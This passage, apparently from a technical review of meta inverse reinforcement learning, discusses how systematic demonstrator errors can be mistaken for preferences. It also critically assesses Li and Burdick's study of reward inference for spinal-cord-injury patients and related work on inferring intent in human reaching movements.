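The same thing happened when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems with five tools and demonstrators who each knew one tool. They checked how often the learned model scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one. The rate was 32% for maximum-entropy IRL, worse than the 50% for a constant reward, and averaged 70% for the feasible-set method. However, the feasible-set method requires someone to supply the bounds. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring validation performance. The method is also not few-shot, since each gridworld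 demonstrator gave 100 trajectories.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

The usual motive for meta-IRL is that human demonstrations are scarce, but few of its experiments use any. The experts in SpriteWorld, in Gleave and Habryka's gridworld and in Yu and colleagues' domains were planners or trained policies, and Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues also worked with simulated robots. Such experts have no misconceptions, and their deviations from optimal behavior are mostly random, as the maximum-entropy model assumes. Chen and colleagues did use human demonstrations, from taxi drivers, but the drivers' true preferences are unknown.

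People also make errors that go in the same direction every time. For example, volunteers steering the home robot by remote control might judge distances badly through its camera and swing wider around furniture than they want to. In the one-weight example, suppose this makes every reading of the weight for keeping clear of furniture too high by 1. The training tasks contain the same error, so the prior's learned mean is also too high by 1. After one demonstration of the new task, the expected squared error is 0.2 from noise plus 1 from the shared error. More demonstrations and more training tasks can reduce only the 0.2.

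Learning from scratch has the same mistake and more noise, with an error of 2, so the prior still helps. But the user gets no warning, because held-out demonstrations contain the mistake too. The learned reward predicts them with an average squared error of 1.2, compared with 2 for the true weight, so a user who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would reject the true weight. Errors that differ from person to person would partly cancel in the mean. Recordings made without the camera would expose the problem, but someone would have to think of making them.

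### Li and Burdick's patients

One early study, Li and Burdick's *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017), did use people. It assumes that a demonstrator has an inherent reward for each state and changes it as little as possible to do a particular task. The method fits one baseline reward per demonstrator and one reward per task, and penalises the difference between them. This resembles Gleave and Habryka's shared average, but the penalty compares the rewards that the networks output for each state instead of the networks' parameters. That avoids the problem of averaging different sets of parameters that compute the same function.

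They tried several penalties. The Euclidean distance between two rewards is 10 whether they differ by 10 points in one state or by 1 point in each of a hundred states. The Huber loss, which grows with the square of small differences but linearly for large ones, is 9.5 in the first case and 50 in the second. It therefore favours rewards that differ from the baseline in a few key states, such as the goal.

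The first test was a simulation of path planning over hilly terrain, in ten random worlds, with up to 16 tasks and up to 10 trajectories per task. Li and Burdick scored each inferred reward by its correlation with the true reward. Sharing a baseline improved accuracy significantly. The Huber loss did best on average, and an entropy-based penalty did very badly.

The second test used recordings of six patients with spinal cord injuries. Each patient sat on a force sensor that tracked their centre of pressure while a physician told them which way to lean. Every patient had one session with electrical stimulation through the skin and one without. Li and Burdick divided the movements into 80,000 states, each combining a position with a direction of motion, and inferred a reward for each instructed direction.

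They report 100 correlations between the inferred rewards and an "ideal reward", which they do not define. The correlations range from −0.39 to 0.50 and average about 0.04, and 41 are negative. They do not compare the inferred rewards with rewards inferred without sharing. The simulation supports the method, but the patient data do not show that it recovered anything the patients wanted.

The application also shows how an impairment can appear as a preference in the inferred reward. The model assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, so a patient who tries to lean left and cannot looks much like one who would rather not. Li and Burdick's *Human motion analysis in medical robotics via high-dimensional inverse reinforcement learning* deliberately assumes that the innate reward encodes a patient's motor skill. That may help a clinician track recovery, but a robot that used the same reward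 to assist the patient would learn to stop helping them lean left.

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether one cost function can explain how different people reach for a target. They fit weights for seven candidate cost terms and let the weights change during the movement, which cut the error in reconstructing trajectories by 27% on average. A single function for all people and postures predicted the movements with high accuracy. This is not meta-learning, since the method fits one shared function instead of a prior that adapts to each person, but it suggests that, for simple reaching, recordings of other people can replace recordings of a new person. Mehrdad and colleagues take the result as support for a unified principle behind such movements. However, a different cost function that happened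 to favour the same reaches would also predict them accurately, and telling the two apart would require testing movements under changed conditions, such as with a weight strapped to the arm.
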